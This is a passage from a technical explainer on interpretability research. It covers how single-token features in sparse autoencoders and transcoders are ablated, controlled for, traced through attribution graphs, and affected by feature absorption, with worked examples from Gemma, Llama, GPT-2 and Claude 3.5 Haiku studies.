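| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

The output effect grows with depth in these models and in Gemma-2-9B. It shrinks with depth in Llama-3.1-8B, where the mean change is −1.83 at layer 1, −0.99 at layer 16 and −0.11 at layer 30.

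The evidence about disruption is weaker because disruption is added up over all later layers, and an early layer has more of them. In a model with 26 layers, there are on average 22.5 layers after each of the first six, but only 2.5 after each of the last six. If removing a feature disrupted every later layer equally, the early total would be nine times the late one, or about six times for the BatchTopK SAEs, which don't cover the last layer. The observed ratios are 16, 7, 7 and 4. Only the ratio of 16, for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, is clearly higher than we would expect from equal disruption.

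A later layer's readout can also change even if that layer didn't use the feature, because a vector we subtract from the residual stream at layer 3 is still missing at layer 20 unless something restores it.

### What a fall in the token's own logit means

After a model reads "red", its logits are predictions for the next token, so the experiment measures how strongly the model predicts another "red", which is rarely a likely continuation. If the feature's decoder vector points towards the unembedding vector of "red", removing the feature directly lowers that logit, as in the three-dimensional example. The logit can therefore fall even if no later layer used the fact that the token was "red".

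The test can also miss features that matter. In "The red car is the colour of", attention may carry information about "red" to the end of the prompt. Removing the "red" feature would then affect the prediction there, but the logits at "red" might hardly change.

The type of dictionary also affects what removing a feature can show. Cho and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream, where subtracting a "red" feature removes part of the token's embedding. Any effect on later steps shows that the model needs the token's identity, but not that an MLP layer did anything useful with it. Removing a transcoder feature leaves the embedding in place, so it is a better test of whether the feature adds anything to the input.

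Some of the removed features were probably not single-token features. One was the Gemma-2-2B feature for "al" at layer 22, which seems to activate on "et" and predict "al". Removing it lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38. This measurement is useful because "al" is a likely next token after "et", but it measures the effect of an output-token feature.

This kind of mistake could explain much of the growth with depth in the Gemma-2 models. Their embedding and unembedding share one matrix, so in late layers the detector will tend to pick up features that promote a token. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices and shows no such growth. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation by sorting the features by what activates them.

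### Controls that point in the same direction

Removing any feature whose decoder vector points towards a token's embedding might lower that token's logit. To test this, Cho and colleagues looked for control features whose cosine similarity with the embedding was within 0.02 of the single-token feature's. The median single-token feature had between zero and two such controls among the 16,384 features of a Gemma-2-2B layer, and none in the four Llama layers they examined.

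The median logit change was −0.0032 for 590 single-token features and +0.00004 for 315 closely matched controls from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The difference was significant in four of the five layers. In the fifth, layer 6, which had only 11 controls, the difference was in the opposite direction.

For a broader comparison, they took the five most closely aligned controls for each feature, however large the gap in cosine similarity. The median gap was 0.18 for GemmaScope and 0.51 for LlamaScope. The LlamaScope gap is very large, given that a typical single-token feature at layer 1 of Llama has a similarity of only 0.65. Single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. The table shows the mean logit changes for five of them.

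| SAEs and layer | Single-token features | Most closely aligned controls |
|---|---|---|
| GemmaScope, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| GemmaScope, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| LlamaScope, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| LlamaScope, layer 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
| LlamaScope, layer 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

So alignment alone doesn't explain the result, although in Llama even poorly matched controls reproduce between a third and two thirds of the effect.

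These controls only partly address the objection, because the direct effect depends on the feature's activation as well as its direction. In a model with one shared matrix, removing a control with the same alignment and an equally long contribution should directly lower the logit by about the same amount. The closely matched controls had almost no effect, which suggests that most of them were weakly active or inactive at those positions.

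A stricter control would subtract an artificial vector at the same positions. This vector should have the same length as the feature's contribution and the same dot product with the token's unembedding vector, but otherwise point in a random direction. If the logit falls just as much, the fall isn't evidence of anything specific to the feature.

### How a feature can be "redundant" and still have a large effect

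The recovery figures in the first table seem to contradict the logit changes. Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest median logit fall, yet 98% of its features count as recovered. Cho and colleagues describe these features as locally redundant, meaning that other features still represent the token. GemmaScope features on Gemma-2 have much smaller effects, but only 62–71% of them recover.

The logit change is measured at the model's final output, while recovery is measured at the layer where the feature was removed. The logit lens reads the activation at that layer and ranks all tokens by score. A feature counts as recovered if its token stays within twice its former rank, or within the top five if that limit is looser. No layer runs between the removal and this reading, so "recovery" doesn't involve any repair and shows only whether the token still ranks about as high in what remains of the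 activation.

A token's rank can also stay the same when its logit falls a lot, or change a lot when its logit barely falls. Suppose "red" has a logit of 14 and the next-highest token has 9. A fall of 2 is large, but "red" stays in first place. If "red" is instead in 50th place with a logit of 3.00, and a hundred other tokens have logits between 2.98 and 3.00, a fall of 0.02 moves it to about 150th place, and the feature no longer counts as recovered.

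Gemma-2's shared matrix may matter here too. With it, removing a feature the detector selected lowers the token's logit-lens score directly. In Llama, removing such a feature may barely change the score at that layer.

The comparison between SAE families is hard to interpret because LlamaScope SAEs were tested only on Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek variant, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that all three families were compared on the same model. The difference between families could come from the models, the SAEs or both. Results also vary within a family. Recovery for GemmaScope is 91% on Gemma-3-1B, and the median logit change for LlamaScope is about 120 times as large on Llama-3.1-8B as on the DeepSeek variant.

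### Comparing SAEs on the same model

Comparisons on the Gemma models are more informative because they keep the model fixed. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which a GemmaScope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE for the same layer both had a feature for the same token. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by an average of 278 places, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope feature, and caused nearly twice as much disruption in later layers. The recovery rates were almost equal, at 68% and 66%.

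How much the two SAEs differ depends on the kind of token. Removing a feature disrupted nearly the same number of later layers with both SAEs for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of function words. For "al" at layer 22, the logit fell by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

To test whether GemmaScope's JumpReLU activation function might be the cause, Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal size at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, using 142 matched tokens. This time the JumpReLU features had the larger effect, 311 places against 200 for TopK. They conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families, which leaves factors such as training data, dictionary size and other training details.

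That conclusion is plausible, but the reversal depends partly on the measure. The same layer gives a different picture when we look at logits:

| SAE at layer 1 | Average active features (L0) | Mean logit change |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | −0.152 |
| TopK | 50 | −0.094 |
| TopK | 75 | −0.060 |
| TopK | 100 | −0.036 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 |

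Here the TopK features have the larger effect in three of four settings, which agrees with the BatchTopK result. These averages cover all single-token features in each SAE, not only those for matched tokens, so they don't refute the other comparison. They show that sparsity matters for TopK, and that a claim about which SAE has more important features should specify the L0 and the measure.

A comparison by Cho and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the training recipe matters. They tested GemmaScope against another JumpReLU SAE at the same layer. On a log scale where each unit is a doubling, the median damage was 0.51 for GemmaScope and 2.06 for the other SAE.

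Removing a feature can have a different effect when the SAE is trained with a different random seed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer of a vision model, with identical settings except for the seed, and paired their features by decoder direction. Li removed each feature and its partner separately and compared the changes in the model's whole output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, while no randomly shuffled pairs did.

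Similar directions aren't enough because the two features may activate at different positions. Li measures the relative squared difference between their contributions as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activations across positions, and $r$ is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. With $r = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the difference is 0.29, above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to half the size. Applied to single-token features, this would show whether two features for "red" really do the same thing, which matching them by token can't establish.

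### Better measurements for a circuit

A circuit explains how a model reaches a particular answer, so the most relevant logit is usually the answer's. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and removed features at the word's position. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. When the word was "short", a feature for "short" in a layer 3 SAE affected this score far more than any other feature did.

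This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than a fall in the logit for "short". The model gives its answer at a later position, so information from the feature must have reached that position and affected the choice of letter. To test which part of the feature was responsible, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise words that start with S, removed its direction from the feature's decoder vector, and repeated the ablation. The effect almost disappeared, so the model was using the feature's information about the first letter, not the rest of its information about the word.

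An output-token feature may not promote the token its decoder vector points towards, so it also helps to measure the feature's effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature an output score, which measures how well its effect on the model's predictions matches its top logit-lens tokens. Leaving out features with low scores made steering more successful, even in the later layers of two Gemma-2 models.

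If a circuit has an arrow from the "red" feature to a later feature, we can also measure the later feature's activation before and after removing "red". The activation should fall by roughly the amount the arrow predicts, while later features without an incoming arrow should change little. In the acronym circuit that ends in "DAG", for example, reversing the sign of the features for "Digital" weakened the later features for saying "DA". Measuring the later feature tests a particular connection, whereas a change in the model's answer could come through any path.

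Replacing one token's feature with another's is a more demanding test. We subtract the "red" feature's contribution, add that of the "blue" feature at its usual strength, and check whether the model gives the answer it would give for "blue". Damaging the model can lower the correct answer's logit, but is unlikely to produce the right answer to a different question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku this way on prompts asking for the opposite of "small". When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model answered with the opposite of "hot". The swap worked in several languages, so these features represented a concept rather than a single token, but the method is the same.

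*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar test to groups of features. In a translation task, it removes the group for one language, amplifies the group for another, and checks whether the output is correct for the new language, the original one or neither. We can use the same three outcomes when we replace a transcoder's single-token feature for "red" with the one for "blue". If the answer changes to the one for "blue", later steps rely on the feature. If it stays the same, they may be getting "red" directly from the embedding, which the swap doesn't change. If the answer is unrelated to either, the intervention may have been too strong, and we should repeat it with a smaller change.

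## Tracing what a single-token feature feeds

Removing a feature can show that the model's answer depends on it, but not which later steps use it. With transcoders, we can work this out from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues derive a formula for how much one transcoder feature contributes to another, and applying it to all the features active on a prompt gives a circuit diagram.

### The link between two transcoder features

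Take a feature $i$ in an earlier layer and a feature $j$ in a later one. At a given position, the activation of feature $j$ is

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(f_{\text{enc},j} \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream just before the later MLP and $b_j$ is a learned constant. Since $x$ is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier attention heads and MLP layers, each of these makes its own separate contribution to the dot product. If the earlier transcoder is accurate, we can also replace its MLP layer's output with a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The contribution of feature $i$ is then

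$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(f_{\text{dec},i} \cdot f_{\text{enc},j})}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The fixed part measures how well the direction that feature $i$ writes matches the direction that feature $j$ reads. It leaves out the normalisation before each MLP, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as division by a constant that they estimate for each prompt. The same constant applies to everything feature $j$ reads at a given position, so it doesn't affect which contribution is largest.

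A single-token feature has about the same activation wherever its token occurs, so the prompt affects the feature's direct links mostly by determining whether it is active. Nearly all the information about those links is in the part that stays the same across prompts.

Attention heads can also carry a feature's output to a later position. A head has a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what it copies, and an attention weight $a_{t,s}$, which determines how much position $t$ receives from position $s$. If feature $i$ is active at $s$ and feature $j$ at $t$, the contribution through the head is

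$$z_i\,a_{t,s} \times (f_{\text{enc},j}^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, f_{\text{dec},i})$$

Suppose a "red" feature has an activation of 8 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). A later feature for colour words has the encoder vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), so the fixed part of the direct link is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Now suppose an attention head's matrix turns the decoder vector into (0, 0.3, 0.4), and a "say red" feature at the end of the prompt has the encoder vector (0, 1, 0.5). The fixed part of the link through the head is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

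| Link from the "red" feature | Part that depends on the prompt | Fixed part | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the colour feature, at the same position | 8 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| To "say red" through the head, attention weight 0.4 | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| To "say red" through the head, attention weight 0.05 | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last two rows have the same features and the same weights, but the contribution is eight times smaller when the head attends elsewhere.

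#### Links that exist only in the weights

A feature's role can't be read reliably from the fixed parts of its connections alone, without a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues, who call these parts virtual weights, found that many large ones never have any effect. They measured the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined two features that were never active together. The likely cause is interference, because millions of features share one residual stream and their vectors overlap by accident.

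Some interference in a single-token feature's links is easy to identify. The "red" feature is active only on the token "red", so without attention it can affect later features only at that position. If a later feature is never active on "red", a large positive direct link to it is interference.

A more general remedy is to weight each link by how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

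$$V_{ij} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. Many more of the top connections made sense after this correction. However, Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the results depend on the text. This matters a lot for single-token features, because the correction favours common tokens. Suppose the features for "red" and "mauve" both activate at 8 and both have a virtual weight of 0.7 to the colour feature. If 20% of the colour feature's total activation falls on "red" and 0.1% on "mauve", the corrected weights are 1.12 and 0.0056. On a prompt containing "mauve", though, its feature contributes just as much as the "red" feature would.

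### Why SAE features need gradient-based estimates

The formula doesn't carry over to SAEs, because there is usually at least one MLP layer between two SAE features in different layers. The dot product of a decoder and an encoder vector would cover only the path that bypasses the MLP. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, work with SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues describe this line of work as a mix of interventions and gradient-based approximations of the MLPs. The gradient-based estimate of how much feature $z$ contributes to a later feature $z'$ is

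$$z \times \frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z \times \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

where $y$ is the output of the MLP between them. The derivative $\partial y / \partial z$ depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on the rest of the prompt.

To see the problem in a single neuron, suppose the neuron outputs $\max(0, u - 3)$, where $u$ is the activation of an SAE feature for "red" (again 8) plus whatever the context adds.

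| Added by the context | Neuron's output | Output without "red" | True effect | Estimate from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true effect takes three different values, and in one case the estimate is wrong. We could remove the feature and measure the effect, but that measurement would also apply to only one prompt. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a test showing that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The test wouldn't show whether a feature for English surnames also activates that later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature always does.

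With transcoders, the derivative of the later feature's input is the fixed dot product, so activation times gradient gives the exact contribution. The nonlinear step is now inside each feature, between its encoder vector and its activation. However, this calculation describes the transcoder, and the result holds for the model only as far as the transcoder matches it.

### How to build an attribution graph

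An attribution graph applies this calculation to a whole prompt. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues developed, it has four kinds of node.

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One feature active at one position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct | No | Yes |
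| Output | The logit of one candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the active features, the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder features, and add the error back as a constant. All activations and logits now match those of the original model on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values, so that the only nonlinear steps left are those inside the features.
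4. For each feature or output node, run one backward pass to find how much every earlier node contributes to it directly.
5. Prune the graph.

An edge adds up all the direct paths between two nodes, meaning those that go through the residual stream and attention heads but not through another feature:

$$A_{i \to j} = z_i\; f_{\text{dec},i}^{\top}\, J\, f_{\text{enc},j}$$

The matrix $J$ combines the residual connections and the frozen attention heads between the two nodes. For a cross-layer transcoder, the edge also sums over the decoder vectors for all the layers the feature writes to before node $j$. Apart from constant terms, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function.

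#### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only what has the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They rank the nodes by their influence on the logits and keep those that account for 80% of it. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For another acronym prompt, a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27. At those thresholds, the completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input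 the graph accounts for, was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58.

In a small invented graph, the logit of "red" receives 6 from a "say red" feature and 2 directly from the embedding of "red". The "say red" feature receives 3 from a single-token feature for "red" and 1 from an error node. The single-token feature receives all its input from the embedding.

| Node | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|
| "say red" feature | 6/8 = 0.75 |
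| Single-token feature | 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.56 |
| Error node | 0.75 × 1/4 = 0.19 |
| Embedding | 2/8 + 0.56 = 0.81 |

A single-token feature easily survives pruning, even though it only passes on information from the embedding. A feature's presence in a pruned graph therefore shows that a path runs through it, but doesn't show that it adds anything to what the embedding already carries.

Because pruning uses absolute values, it also keeps nodes that lower the answer's logit. The signs of the original edges show which these are.

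### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from features for the token "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally". In simpler models, an attention head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current token, "Aunt". A single-token feature for "Aunt" could therefore be essential to the answer and still have almost no outgoing edges.

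Something similar may happen to "National" in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". It has very little influence on the answer in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends.

A weak edge is therefore not evidence that a token is unimportant. The experiments on these graphs also held attention fixed, so they tested each graph under its own assumptions but couldn't reveal the effects a token has by changing attention. To look for those effects, we could remove the token feature twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change, and compare the results.

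### When a token feature merely repeats the embedding node

An early single-token feature usually has only one large incoming edge in the graph, from the embedding node at its own position. Both nodes have outgoing edges to the same later features. They carry the same information, because knowing the token is enough to predict the feature's activation.

The embedding and the single-token feature don't necessarily contribute the same amount. Suppose the embedding of "red" in the earlier example is (1, 0, 2). It contributes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 to the colour feature, compared with 5.6 from the single-token feature. If we merge the two nodes, the combined edge is 6.3 and nothing is lost. If we delete the single-token feature and keep only the embedding's edge, we lose almost 90% of the input. With a constant $b_j$ of −1, the colour feature would then be inactive. Deleting a single-token feature is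 therefore safe only if its edges are negligible. Even a feature that carries no information beyond the token can be a necessary step, in which an MLP layer rewrites the token in a direction that later layers read.

Ameisen and colleagues already merge similar features into groups, called supernodes. They do this by hand, because no automatic method covered all their cases, and they generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. There appears to be no published rule for merging a feature with an embedding node, but the following conditions seem reasonable:

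- Nearly all the feature's input comes from the embedding at its own position, either directly or through earlier features for the same token.
- In the original model, the feature's activation is about the same wherever the token occurs.
- The feature and the embedding affect each later node in the same direction. Otherwise, the merged edge hides a cancellation.
- The explanation makes no claim about what the MLP layers do with the token.

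Two layer 8 features of GPT-2 Small show why the graph alone isn't enough. Dunefsky and colleagues traced both without looking at the text. One was a single-token feature for "All". On the prompt they examined, its largest input was 3.5 from a layer 7 feature, which was linked to a layer 0 feature whose de-embedding gave "All". No contribution from the context was larger than 0.23. The layer 8 feature activated most strongly on "All" with and without a leading space, followed by "all". For a circuit that depends only on which word is present, the chain is a good candidate for merging.

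The other feature is a token-in-context feature for "caught" as a participle, although it too seemed to depend almost entirely on the current token. Its main input came from a layer 7 feature with links to layer 0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", but it activated at 19.97 on "He was caught" and at only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the transcoders had lost much of the effect of context. The second condition specifies the original model because a graph built from those transcoders would make the feature look safer to merge than it is.

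Merging can also go wrong when a circuit covers several prompts. If a feature responds to both "red" and "Red", then on a single prompt we can merge it with the embedding of whichever token is present. Across prompts, the two nodes aren't interchangeable, because only the embedding preserves the difference in capitalization.

### The acronym circuit

In the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features for saying their first letters, which then feed "say DAG". Attention heads carry the information from the words to the end of the prompt. The word features also have direct edges to the answer's logit, so part of their effect depends on attention alone. Two more groups of features detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym has started with N.

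| Group of nodes | Kind of feature |
|---|---|
| "Digital", "Analytics", "Group" | Respond to a word in the prompt |
| "in an acronym" | Responds to context |
| "say D_", "say _A", "say DA_" | Promote continuations with certain letters in certain places |
| "say DAG" | Output-token feature |

Only the word features could be single-token features. Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts, so at least some of them may be token-in-context features instead. The difference hardly matters for this prompt, because only the first letter of "Digital" is relevant and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group them for this reason.

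They tested the graph by multiplying the activations in one group of features at a time by −1. Reversing a word's features weakened the letter features directly after them in the graph, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

These results aren't equally strong. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, an intervention is almost guaranteed to confirm an edge from one feature to the next, because the edge is a fixed linear effect when attention is frozen. The real test is whether the effect spreads further as the graph predicts, from the words through the letter features to the answer. The experiments were also somewhat biased in the graph's favour, because the researchers chose the range of layers for each group that lowered the answer's logit most.

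The effect also depended on the strength of the intervention. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer. The "say _A" group contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and "say _A" influences the answer through "say DA_". At a strength of −5, reversing "say _A" did affect the answer. A weak effect at one strength therefore doesn't rule out an edge, but an effect that appears only under an extreme intervention is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that edge.

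The graph also suggests that most of the influence of "Analytics" on the answer passes through letter features in layer 13 and later. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature over a range of layers, they hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, so later features inside the range can't respond. They therefore expected that as they extended the range, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" would level off before layer 13 and then shrink. This prediction is more specific than expecting the answer to become less likely.

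In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in each graph and compared the change in later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a good guide to which features affect which, but any single edge could still be wrong.

### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to predict a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this behavior partly to the layer 10 MLP and studied its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders. On a single prompt, they found a path from early features through attention head 1 of layer 9 to features in layer 10.

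They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is a two-digit number, and picked the layer 10 features whose activations varied most. The strongest inputs to these features through the attention head came from layer 0 features whose de-embeddings were two-digit numbers. The fixed parts of the links, which don't depend on any prompt, also had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. Only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

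The layer 10 features each respond to years in a certain range, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues showed this by comparing two curves for each feature. The first shows how strongly each year would activate the feature, which they calculated by adding up the de-embeddings of the ten layer 0 features most strongly linked to it, weighted by the strength of each link. The second shows how much the feature raises or lowers each year's logit.

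The layer 0 features may be single-token features, but Dunefsky and colleagues don't report which respond to a single number and which to several. The layer 10 features are not single-token features, because they cover a range of numbers and are active at the end of the prompt, where the current token is "17".

For the intervention, they ranked the 100 layer 10 features with the most variable activations, kept the top $k$ and set the others to zero. They did the same with neurons. They scored the result by the total probability of years after the start year minus that of all the others, counting only the two-digit tokens:

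$$\sum_{y' > y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y' \le y} p_{y'}$$

For example, if 90% of the probability fell on numbers above 37, the score for 1737 would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With fewer than 24 components, the transcoder features scored higher than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, though the transcoder never recovered all of it. The score dropped sharply at the 24th feature, which promotes all the years about equally and so doesn't help choose between them.

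This intervention supports the role of the layer 10 features, but it tests only the last part of the circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues didn't remove the layer 0 features or swap one number's features for another's, so the evidence for that part of the path comes from attributions and weights. The attention head may, for example, get "37" mostly from the embedding, with the layer 0 features adding little. Comparing the two contributions through the head would test this. Whatever the result, merging each layer 0 feature with its embedding node wouldn't affect the main claim, which is only that the start year activates the right features in layer 10. A claim about what the layer 0 MLP does with the year would need that test.

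### A word the model hasn't written yet

A feature labelled with a word can also be active when that word isn't in the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examines prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to choose "an" over "a" before it writes the noun. In the graph for Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" are active on "is". They feed features that promote the start of that word, which in turn feed features that promote "an".

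The "Digital" features in the acronym circuit are active on the word "Digital" and pass that information to later features. The "accountant" features can't be repeating an embedding node, because the prompt has no "accountant" token. They get their input from earlier features and promote a word that the model will output later. Merging them with a token or deleting them as restatements of the input would remove the part of the circuit that explains why the model outputs "an".

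The study found such features automatically by selecting those that were active at the end of the prompt and met at least one of two criteria: they promoted the planned word or its beginning, or the word appeared in at least five of the ten examples that activated them most strongly.

| Intervention on the planned-word features | When the right article is "an" | When the right article is "a" |
|---|---|---|
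| Set to zero where the model was right | Correct article less likely | Almost no effect |
| Multiply by 5 where the model was wrong | Correct article much more likely | Almost no effect |

The difference between the columns makes sense because "a" is far more common than "an", so a model can get the "a" cases right by default. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Multiplying randomly chosen features by 5 didn't improve the results, but setting random features to zero sometimes made them worse.

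An "accountant" feature might also raise the logit of "an" directly, because its decoder vector points partly in that direction. To test this, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. Setting the planned-word features to zero then did less harm, and multiplying them by 5 hurt about as often as it helped. Most of their effect therefore seems to pass through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". An attribution graph predicts such indirect effects, which a logit-lens reading of one decoder vector would miss.

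Input and output features are less distinct than these roles suggest. The planned-word features seem to represent the word in general, not just when the model is planning it. The same feature could be active on "accountant" in one text, where it represents the input, and on "is" in another, where it represents a likely upcoming output. In the Spanish version of the task, where the model chooses between "el" and "la", the features respond to the planned word in English. So we should classify each node by its position and incoming edges, not by its feature's label.

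## Checking whether a token feature has taken over from a general one

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on the prompt, so it omits any general feature that should be active but isn't. For example, feature 6510 in a GemmaScope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B looks like a "starts with S" feature. It activates on most tokens that begin with S, but not on " short", where the single-token feature for "short" from the earlier ablation example activates instead. That feature also supplies the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues discovered this problem and call it feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general feature appears to cover.

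The "short" feature adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream as the general feature does. It doesn't look like a first-letter feature, because its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But its activation is about five times as strong, which makes up for the lower similarity.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

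Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The model's activation is $s$ on other S words and $s + w$ on "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both perfectly:

| Dictionary | General feature writes | "short" feature writes | Activations on other S words | Activations on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
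| Separate | $s$ | $w$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbed | $s$ | $s + w$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The absorbed dictionary needs one active feature on "short" instead of two, so its sparsity penalty on that token is half as large. Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If the token feature writes $w + \delta s$ and the general feature's encoder vector is $s - \delta w$, reconstruction stays perfect and the activations on "short" add up to $2 - \delta$. Training therefore favours raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1.

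The proof lets the token feature's decoder vector grow longer. Many SAEs fix the length at 1, which forces the token feature's activation up to $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ instead. When $\delta = 1$, the total activation then falls from 2 to 1.41, so absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty, but by less. A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another feature. A small BatchTopK experiment produced the same pattern.

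The general feature's decoder vector is still exactly $s$ after absorption, so what it writes looks normal. Its encoder vector has changed to $s - w$, whose two terms cancel on "short". A difference between the encoder and decoder vectors could help detect absorption, although it can have other causes.

In a toy experiment with four perpendicular directions, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one of them occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE absorbed the common direction into the rarer one's feature. The general feature can still activate weakly, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When the strength of the common direction varied slightly, its feature activated at 0.22 in a typical case where both directions were present, compared with 1.00 when the common direction occurred alone. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific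 direction appeared without the common one 5% of the time.

Some later work uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study when one shared direction, such as "fruit", replaces separate features for "apple" and "pear". Suppose $k$ members of a family are present at once, each active feature costs $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of what is specific to each member. Separate features cost $\lambda k$, while the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared direction is cheaper when

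$$\lambda(k - 1) \ge \alpha^2 k$$

For a family of words at a single position, $k$ is 1 because only one word is there. The left side is then zero, so the same comparison favours token features over the shared direction if the dictionary has room for every word.

### How Chanin and colleagues measured it

The first-letter task suits this measurement because the correct answer is always known. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier, on the residual stream at the word's position, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. The probe shows whether information about the first letter is present, even when no single feature represents it well.

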